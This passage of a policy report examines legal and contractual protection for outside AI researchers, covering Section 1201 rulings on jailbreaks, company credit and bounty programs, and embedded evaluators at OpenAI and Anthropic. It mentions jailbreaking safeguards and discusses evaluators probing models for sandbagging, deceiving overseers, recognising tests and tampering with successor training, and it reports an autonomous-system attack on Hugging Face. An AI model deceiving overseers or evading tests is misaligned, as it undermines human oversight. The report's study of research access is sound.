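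The petition had support from a group of academics that included Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the 2024 safe harbor proposal, and from the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office calling for specific protections for AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

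Supporters had to show that Section 1201 hindered researchers. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (August 2024) listed technical controls that researchers had encountered, including filters that block prompts, limits on how often an account can send requests, and restrictions on access to a model's outputs.

The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian adopted the Office's recommendations in full. However, the Office's reasoning was useful to researchers. As the Center explains, the Office concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201:

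- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around rate limits

The Hacking Policy Council cited these controls as evidence that Section 1201 obstructed research, but also asked the Copyright Office to confirm that getting around them was legal. The Office agreed that it was legal. It therefore rejected the first argument, since researchers did not need an exemption from a ban that did not apply to them.

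The Center thinks researchers threatened with a Section 1201 suit over these techniques may now have grounds to call the threat "bogus". This largely removes the worry that a jailbreak might count as breaking a digital lock. The language researcher can translate her questions without much fear of Section 1201, even if the company hasn't waived its claims.

Still, an agency's reading of a statute is weaker than an exemption, because a court could disagree with it. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also concluded that the ruling reduced the legal risk but gave less protection than requested. The Council's examples included getting around restrictions on outputs, but the Center's list does not mention every way of doing so. The Center also warns that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security, so the researcher with the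 encrypted phone app remains at risk.

The ruling also did not change the CFAA, so opening a new account after a written ban remains risky under that law. This is another reason for a safe harbor to address each statute separately.

Companies are still trying to use Section 1201 against people who get around the barriers on online services. In 2025 Reddit sued SerpAPI, which sells data copied from Google's search results, and the AI search company Perplexity, claiming that they had circumvented technical protections. Google also sued SerpAPI. A judge dismissed Google's case in July 2026 but left it free to file again (Masnick 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that Reddit's suit threatens research that depends on analyzing large amounts of online material. The defendants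 are businesses accused of copying data on a commercial scale, so neither case shows that AI developers would sue academics.

### The round now under way

The Copyright Office has begun the next round, whose exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, it announced it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. First-round comments on new proposals are due December 7, 2026, opposing comments February 22, 2027, and replies March 22, 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

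Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Copyright Office wants to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, among others. Renewal would continue to protect people who look for security flaws in AI products but would not extend the protection to research on bias.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped the proposals into ten classes. Gayed names six of the classes, including captioning, smart TVs and video games, and none concerns AI research. If no one petitioned for an AI research exemption by the August 24 deadline, researchers will probably have to wait for the round that takes effect in 2030.

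Even if a petition succeeded, the Librarian could exempt people only from the ban on circumventing digital locks, not from the separate ban on distributing tools for doing so, as the U.S. Copyright Office pointed out when it opened the round. A researcher could then break the encryption on a model file but might not be able to publish the program she used, which would make it harder for others to check her results. Jailbreak prompts should be safer to publish because the Office does not consider using them to be circumvention.

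### Protection in other laws and codes

Legislation could protect researchers from companies that have made no promise, and a company could not withdraw that protection. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, provides some of this protection. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, they agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing results.

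The code attaches conditions much like those in software security. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, which is a much firmer limit than Anthropic's open-ended rule.

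The code's main weakness is that it protects only a small group. Developers choose the evaluators using published criteria, and the access is meant for studying systemic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The language researcher, who opened an account and began asking questions, would probably not qualify. The code is also not a contract between her and the developer, so if the developer broke its word, she could only hope that EU regulators would act.

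American states have so far focused on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, August 2026) reviewed ten state bills on the most advanced AI models and found that none includes a safe harbor for security research done with a model's help. One Michigan bill, HB 4668, would require large developers to plan for several kinds of critical risk, including a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model".

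The bill places no duty on researchers, but a developer that has to plan for such attacks has a reason to block requests that resemble them. A security researcher who uses a model to sort scan results may send very similar requests. These bills could therefore make testing harder even though none of them forbids it. The review concerned people who use AI to find flaws in other software, but people who study the models themselves send suspicious-looking requests even more often.

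Some European governments are considering broader permission for security research. In July 2026 Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure operators. Researchers could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery", according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The newsletter contrasts this with a model clause in a guide from five government agencies. That clause depends on the researcher's "good-faith effort to comply". Under the Latvian draft, a court could look at what data a researcher accessed without having to decide her intent. The draft would help AI researchers only if the company they tested provided essential services or operated critical infrastructure.

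A statutory defense can be drafted so narrowly that it protects very few researchers. *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026 that the defense in a reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the United Kingdom's anti-hacking law, would benefit only 300 of 69,600 researchers in the country. A company's voluntary promise has faults, but it at least applies to anyone who follows the rules.

### Conditional protection for auditors

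*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, treats legal risk as an obstacle to building an auditing profession. Auditors usually have far less money than the developers they examine, and a lawsuit could cost them much more than they earned from the audit. The paper gives the example of a company that sues its auditor because an unfavorable audit led to a backlash or a fall in its share price. Auditors who fear being sued may turn down work on the riskiest systems, where an outside check would be most useful.

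The paper proposes a safe harbor that depends on the auditor's conduct. If an oversight body for auditors existed, its standards could help define good practice and give a court a more definite test than each side's idea of good faith.

Such protection can go too far. Suppose an auditor misses a serious fault in a medical chatbot and a patient is harmed. If the law shielded the auditor for acting in good faith, and the developer could cite the favorable audit as proof of care, the patient might have nobody to sue. The paper warns against this liability gap. Protecting auditors carries much more of this risk than protecting the language researcher, because other people rely on an auditor's approval, while the researcher only reports what the chatbot wrote.

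According to the paper, developers could come close to the same result without waiting for a law by making contractual commitments. They could publish explicit permission to test, open reporting channels for a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. These commitments would go further than the disclose.io clause, which was written for security research and does not mention accounts.

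A published commitment of this kind could have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's, because the company would still write the terms and could change them. Careful drafting would remove most of these weaknesses. The company could state that the policy in force on the day of a test governs that test, give 90 days' notice before narrowing the policy, and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes about good faith. It could also sign an agreement with a researcher before she starts, which would make it much harder for the company to argue later that it was never bound.

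## Accounts, research credits and approved exemptions

A company can close a researcher's account without breaking its promise not to sue her. If the model runs only on the company's computers, losing the account ends her study. A technical safe harbor would protect her from this and from similar penalties, such as tighter rate limits, as long as she follows the agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues argued that users are worse off without one, because fear of suspension keeps honest testers away from weaknesses that attackers exploit regardless of the rules.

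Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by using another account, and forbids anyone else to give a banned person access. If it banned the doctoral student halfway through her 6,000 prompts, her supervisor would also break the rules by lending her an account.

Companies give researchers credits to pay for prompts, early access to models before public release, and relaxed safeguards so that models refuse less often. None of these changes what the usage policy forbids, though they are easy to mistake for protection. A researcher needs an exemption to do what the policy forbids. If she is testing the safeguards, she wants them left on but enforcement turned off, so that she doesn't lose her account for sending thousands of forbidden requests. Few programs offer that combination.

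### Anthropic's credits and its two exemptions

Anthropic gives free API credits to people who study AI safety and alignment (how to make a model pursue the goals people intend), if it considers their topic a high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, as it stood in May 2026, staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and usually give successful applicants $1,000 in credits. Anthropic doesn't notify rejected applicants because, it says, it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves the right to reject any application for any reason.

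$1,000 is a useful sum for a study of single answers. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. If the student's prompts averaged 100 tokens and the answers 500, her whole experiment would cost about $156. Tests of agents, which may work for hours on one task, would use up the money much faster.

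The usage policy is a bigger problem for her. Anthropic tells participants that they are not exempt from it and that staff will act whenever an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", but it does not say what those thresholds are. The rate is presumably the share of all prompts that are forbidden, which would be close to zero for the hiring study and close to 100% for the student's experiment. If she shared a single account with her research group, as Anthropic advises, her colleagues' ordinary work would lower the rate, but a suspension would stop their work too.

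Her experiment would also look like conduct Anthropic has said it punishes. In 2025 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If Anthropic approves, it labels the researcher's account, presumably so that its enforcement staff will not act against it. This amounts to a technical safe harbor, and it would supply the prior authorization that Anthropic requires for jailbreaking. But a researcher who knows nobody at the company has no way to apply. Anthropic directs people who focus on jailbreaks to its private bounty instead, which mainly concerns biological threats.

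The language researcher qualifies for neither route unless she has a collaborator at Anthropic. Even if she were awarded the credits, using them could put her account at risk.

Anthropic adjusts its usage policy for some customers. It may sign contracts with government bodies that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A similar contract could exempt a research team, naming the forbidden subjects it may test and the dates of the tests. The student's contract would also need to let her train her filter on Claude's outputs, because Anthropic forbids customers to train AI models on them without authorization.

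### OpenAI's credits and the wait for them

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* encourages early-stage researchers and people with little money or institutional support to apply. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits four to six weeks after the decision.

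If the language researcher applies the day after OpenAI finishes its September review, she waits about 13 weeks for the December review and up to six more for the money, or up to about 19 weeks in all. The wait could reach nearly five and a half months if OpenAI held its reviews at the start of September and the end of December. Neither figure includes the time OpenAI takes to decide, which it doesn't limit. Anthropic's applicants wait at most five weeks for a review.

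OpenAI's list of research interests suits her well. It includes improving models in low-resource languages, how people could misuse the API, what kinds of red teaming would help developers, and fairness, which covers the hiring study. Yet OpenAI tells participants that they are "still bound" by its usage policies, which since November have banned "unsolicited safety testing". If OpenAI had approved her proposal, she could reasonably argue that it had solicited her test, but she would be making that argument to OpenAI after it had suspended her.

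Researchers who receive a warning or lose access can appeal through OpenAI's help center if they believe OpenAI acted in error. This helps when a classifier has wrongly flagged a harmless study as an attack, but it helps the student much less, because she did send 6,000 forbidden requests. If the usage policy applies to her in full, with no exception for research, OpenAI can reject her appeal without making an error.

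In its older *Sharing & publication policy*, which still mentions GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, particularly on weaknesses, safety problems and bias. It asks researchers to report safety or security issues immediately, and says it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. That could mean fixing the flaw before attackers read about it, but the wording is loose enough to cover action against the researcher's account as well.

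### Early access before a model's release

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to unreleased models, including its early reasoning model o3-mini. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, participants could build new evaluations or "controlled demonstrations" of how a model might cause serious harm without further protections. OpenAI preferred demonstrations that were not yet possible with widely used models.

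This was a bolder invitation than the credit program, but OpenAI added no protection for the people who accepted it. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) kept its ordinary business terms in force and allowed the company to review prompts and answers to enforce the rules, and to withdraw any feature without notice. Participants could use the models only for safety research. They could not share their access, try to extract OpenAI's technology or train a model on the outputs, so the student could have tested her mixed-language prompts but not built her filter.

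OpenAI presumably would not have punished someone for a demonstration it had asked for, but a participant who lost access halfway through would have had no written right to get it back. The terms had an advantage over a private bounty because OpenAI did not add a duty of confidentiality or require participants to give it feedback.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has held another open round of this kind. Anthropic does not offer unreleased models through its credit program and reserves them for what it calls a "very limited number" of testing partnerships. By mid-2026 the US government was also deciding who could use some new models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with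 an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. It then got permission to restore one, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of government approval the long-term default and expected a wider release within weeks. The restrictions on these models were brief, but they showed a limit of any company's safe harbor. Even if a developer promises never to suspend a researcher, she will lose access if the government orders the model offline or excludes people of her nationality.

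### Relaxed safeguards for vetted users

Companies have built more elaborate programs for people who use AI in cybersecurity and biology. Someone repairing a network may need working attack code, and someone developing a vaccine may ask questions that a weapons maker would also ask. A company that knows who is asking and why can safely block fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that exploits a published security flaw, to check whether a repair works. GPT-5.5 refuses or suggests safer alternatives to an ordinary user, but writes the exploit for a vetted defender. If the defender then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber carries it out. OpenAI said wider access would require more confidence about who was using the model, which systems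 they were targeting and whether they had permission.

Anthropic's equivalent has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organizations, according to the December 2, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual applicants describe their security work, prove their identity with a government document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

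Only organizations can apply for the other tiers. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission. An organization's own testing team needs to provide evidence such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks, although reviews were taking longer in December. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

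OpenAI has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, and it was the only tier open to individual applicants as of November 30, 2026. An organization needs Red to reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, lets an independent researcher on its lowest tier use Claude Mythos 5.2 with relaxed cyber safeguards.

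In biology, the companies mostly deal with institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organizations, which may use the program only for the research described in their approved application. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. These institutions request the form from their account representative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories at American universities can also apply for its specialized biology model through an academic plan.

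OpenAI trained that model, GPT-Rosalind, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and chose not to block unsafe answers automatically in real time, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's main safeguard is vetting customers, backed by monitoring and the power to revoke access.

In 2025, Anthropic said it used a similar method, vetting some users by hand before giving them models without its usual classifier restrictions. It looked at whether their organization was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. By September 2026 it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government and planned to open to more scientists.

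These programs do little for people who study how models fail. Members of the Cyber Verification Program may attack a bank's network with the bank's consent, but the program doesn't give them permission to attack Claude. Anthropic keeps its usage policy in force "in full" and changes only the cyber safeguards, so the language researcher would get the same refusals about self-harm as before. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* states that the company's usage policies also still apply to users with trusted access.

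Relaxed safeguards can spoil a safety study. The student wants to know how often the public chatbot complies with mixed-language phishing requests. If she tested a version that refuses less, she would be measuring a product that most people never use.

A less restricted model would be better than the public version for studying how much a model could help an attacker who had already got past its safeguards. A biosecurity laboratory could measure the less restricted model's knowledge and then compare it with the public version's answers. OpenAI lists biosafety and biosecurity among the activities it may approve.

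The researcher's institution would have to accept demanding terms that protect OpenAI, whereas a safe harbor protects the researcher from the company. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund at its sole discretion, and the institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Except for some government bodies, the institution must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

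### The private jailbreak bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI authorize selected outsiders to attack their models' safeguards on biological weapons through private bounties. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI pays up to $50,000. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

For a safety researcher, one advantage of Anthropic's bounty over the verification programs is that participants attack the real defenses, because the free model they receive has the same classifiers as the public version. They are given a set of harmful biological questions and look for a method that gets detailed answers to many of them. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

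Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, who else takes part, or details of the models and classifiers. Anthropic may use, share or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely. Participants may not publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

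Keeping the questions secret makes sense because they list what a weapons maker most needs to know. Keeping a jailbreak secret also makes sense while it still works, but the case is weaker once Anthropic has fixed the flaw. An old jailbreak may still work on another company's model, but researchers could describe the general method and leave out the exact wording. Anthropic can currently refuse publication for any reason, including embarrassment, so a doctoral student who needs published papers would take a serious risk by spending a year in the program.

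Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty that began with a small group from an earlier program, with new researchers applying for an invitation. At the time of its 2025 report, TIME knew of one universal jailbreak found through the bounty. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. The public knows this because Anthropic chose to release it, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many attempts failed or how close they came.

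The table compares the main programs by what they do to the usage policy.

| Program | Who can apply | What they receive | Effect on the usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research credits | Safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 in credits | None |
| Anthropic, internal approval | Close collaborators of employees | A labeled account | Exemption, if approved |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Relaxed cyber safeguards | None |
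| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Individuals, by application | A free model; up to $35,000 | Authorizes attacks within the program |
| OpenAI, research credits | Researchers in supported countries | Up to $1,000 in credits | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models | None |
| OpenAI, special access for life sciences | Institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers in biology | None |
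| OpenAI, biology bounty | Individuals, by application | Up to $50,000 | Presumably authorizes attacks within the program |

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cohere and Mistral

It is harder to establish what other large developers offer outside researchers in December 2026. The 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, whose findings are nearly three years old, found a researcher access program at Cohere but none at Google, and counted Meta's public release of its Llama 2 model as a form of researcher access. Google was later planning grants for selected people to study jailbreaks, and Cohere now considers research exceptions by email, but neither shows that a researcher can get a standing exemption from enforcement. The review did not cover Microsoft or the French developer Mistral, and it is unclear whether either company exempts researchers' accounts.

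Meta partly avoids the account problem by releasing model weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on her own computer, where the developer has no account to suspend. Longpre and colleagues named this as one reason so much red teaming used Llama models. Mistral has also released the weights of many of its models. The license still binds the researcher, but the developer cannot cut off her access or change the model during an experiment.

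Testing a downloaded model can't replace testing a hosted chatbot, though. The company may add filters, hidden instructions or search tools to its product, and any of these could change the chatbot's answers. If the language researcher found that a downloaded model gave self-harm advice in her language, she still wouldn't know whether the hosted chatbot does the same. She would also need suitable hardware, which for a large model can cost far more than $1,000.

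The EU's Digital Services Act offers another kind of access. Article 40 lets researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) suggests that the Act could cover AI products that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into these platforms. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two groups that investigate algorithms, have used Article 40 to ask Microsoft for data, including data on how the public uses Copilot. Such data could show what people ask a chatbot and how it answers, but Article 40 does not exempt anyone from a usage policy.

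### Vetting and the charge of favoritism

Companies have sound reasons to check who gets special treatment. OpenAI wants to tell well-run biology laboratories from people "without a legitimate scientific need", and it cannot do that by reading prompts. People who have proved their identity also have more to lose if they misuse a model. Money for free credits is limited, so a company that receives thousands of requests has to turn most of them down.

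Critics object to who selects the researchers and how. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programs. People without connections might never hear back. Longpre's team acknowledged that a backlog caused by limited staffing could explain part of this. Their evidence came from informal conversations and included no acceptance rates, so it cannot show how much connections mattered.

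Harrington and Vermeulen, of the consultancy AWO, reached a similar conclusion from documents and interviews with researchers, the interviews mostly conducted in March and April 2024. They called developers "gatekeepers" who could favor research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also doubted that the selection processes had enough staff or transparency to earn trust. The Mozilla Foundation supported their work. They chose which companies to examine partly by using the 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, so the two studies overlap.

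Under Anthropic's written rules, researchers working outside the bounty can get an exemption only through an employee who already works with them. The company may trust its staff to vouch for people they know, a check that takes little effort and is fairly reliable. But this excludes everyone the staff don't know, and critics of Anthropic are probably less likely to work closely with its employees, so the process could favor friends even if no one intends it to.

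The volume of applications explains the lack of detailed feedback but not the lack of rejection messages, which could be automated at almost no cost. It also does not explain why Anthropic can aim to decide within two days when an individual requests relaxed cyber safeguards, while a jailbreak researcher without a contact has no form to fill in. Anthropic could reply that a passport is easier to check than a research plan, and that cyber customers pay for their use. Both points are fair, but the same identity check could support a modest exemption for studies of phishing or hate speech, with closer review for weapons research.

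The subsidies also reflect these priorities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces an initial 10,000 subscription seats for scientists who use Claude, and credits for projects in more fields. This support is useful and there is nothing improper about it, but a company gets better publicity from a biologist who makes a discovery with Claude than from a linguist who shows that Claude gives dangerous advice. If a program serves both kinds of researcher, the people who choose the recipients should not work in the marketing department or report to it.

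### Independent vetting and faster appeals

Longpre and colleagues proposed letting trusted outside bodies vet researchers. They suggested international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons, as well as Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. If the language researcher studied one of those languages, Masakhane could judge her plan much better than a company employee who cannot read her prompts.

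But these partners would be accountable for any misuse, so a cautious university might turn down the same sensitive studies that a company would.

Longpre and colleagues cite two related proposals, one for a special research API with outside review and one from Stanford researchers for a board that would consider requests for deeper access to foundation models. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independently mediated access program, addressing policymakers instead of companies. They expected their most ambitious goals to require policy intervention. That seems right, since a developer has little commercial reason to give up control over who examines its product.

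Longpre and colleagues suggested a less demanding commitment for companies that want to keep control over who gets access. The company would publish its selection criteria and answer every applicant within a fixed time, with reasons. The public could then see whether it rejected critics more often than friends. This would take more work than saying nothing, but the company could still reject anyone it considers dangerous.

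A better appeals process would help researchers whom a classifier has mistaken for attackers. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a fast track for researchers. Under the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketched, an appeal would take perhaps 30 days, and the company could ask the head of the researcher's department whether the institution supported the work. An account with no registered plan would get no special treatment, and the company could suspend it as usual.

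Thirty days is a long delay for an experiment, even if it is fast for a committee. The student plans to publish three months after her tests, and if the company updated its model during the appeal, her first 3,000 answers would no longer be comparable with the rest. A company could reduce the damage by leaving the account open at a lower rate limit while the reviewer decides, unless the prompts concern weapons or illegal images. It could also keep the old version of the model available to her until the experiment ends.

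## Evaluators under contract or inside the company, and what they may publish

If OpenAI or Anthropic suspended the doctoral student's account, she could lose a month or more. An organization that the company has invited to test its models runs less risk of suspension, because a contract authorizes its work. It can also examine systems that customers never see. In exchange, it usually needs the company's consent to publish at least part of what it writes, while the student needs no approval for her paper unless she wants the protection of a disclosure policy.

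### What invited evaluators see

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, outside groups studied whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks.

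Groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety also tested models with and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Several organizations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps evaluators detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A deliberate failure can look like a mistake from the answer alone, but the reasoning may show that it was intentional.

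OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few groups outside the major laboratories could run experiments on the scale this required, so the reviewers relied on OpenAI's own experiments, examining its plans and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its process in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt.

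OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct pressure to report favorable findings, but an assessor that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to be blunt.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, as participants in the private jailbreak bounties do. In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from these contracts.

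The agreement defines confidential information broadly, covering OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. By default, an evaluator may not disclose what it found or the conditions it worked under. If those conditions are secret, readers cannot judge a favorable report because they don't know what the evaluator agreed to leave out. OpenAI lifted part of this secrecy when it published the excerpts.

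The evaluator may still use its results in noncommercial research and academic publications, but it must get OpenAI's written permission before disclosing confidential information and submit any text for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews such texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer.

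OpenAI has approved substantial work under this system. It cites METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on its o1 model and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. These publications don't show how often OpenAI refuses approval, because an evaluator that was refused would probably have to keep that confidential too.

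OpenAI treats unreleased models more strictly. Its confidential information includes "Non-Public Models", everything they produce, and any work product an evaluator creates by using them. The term covers any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, including individual "versions and snapshots".

Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it lies to its overseers. OpenAI retrains the model and in May releases a version that no longer lies. The evaluator can ask for approval to publish its results on the May version. But OpenAI never released the March checkpoint, so those results stay confidential unless OpenAI gives specific permission. The March results may matter more, since they show what the training produced before anyone corrected it. The same problem affects every result from a helpful-only model that OpenAI keeps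 private.

A third excerpt, apparently from a different form of agreement, is less restrictive. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. An exception lets researchers include results from publicly available versions in noncommercial publications, but it expressly excludes results from unreleased versions. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

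The language researcher can publish the public chatbot's failure rate as soon as she has counted the failures. An invited laboratory that ran the same test under the contract in the first excerpt would need OpenAI's written approval to publish, even though it probably knows far more about why the chatbot fails.

Anthropic has held equally strong rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could veto their review for METR and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the review was fairly light, based only on the company's internal risk report, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would have used its veto against a damaging investigation.

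### The pledges of September 2026

By late summer 2026, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had given evaluators a new argument for more access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

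Apollo Research gave several reasons why evaluators should not focus on a model's last checkpoint. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm there, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot inspect that monitoring. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

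Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to such concerns that month in an essay on slowing AI development. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training and finished models. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

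According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

The phrase describes what evaluators may see but doesn't specify what they may disclose. An evaluator with exactly an employee's rights could read internal documents and question colleagues, but she usually wouldn't be allowed to publish what she learned, and the company could dismiss her.

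One objection to Amodei's pledge concerned METR, the organization he named as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties. He also thought METR had too few staff, and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

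Accountants are a fair standard of comparison, but that standard is hard to meet in a small field where the people who understand these systems tend to know each other. The concern about revocation is more serious because it would apply to any evaluator. Unlike a bank with its examiners, an AI company that embeds evaluators voluntarily can send them home after a bad report or decline to renew the arrangement.

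### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic put its pledge into practice on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how evaluations can go wrong and who don't hold equity in the company or depend on it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact sensitive information in categories it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

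This was a clear improvement on the terms Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under, which let Anthropic stop publication altogether. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said in its headline that the company would be unable to silence its evaluators, which was correct in that Anthropic could no longer veto publication. But a company that alone decides what counts as sensitive can still remove a good deal from a report.

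Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consultancy, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organizations, each with its own subject to assess. OpenAI called them embedded assessors and said they would see some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed.

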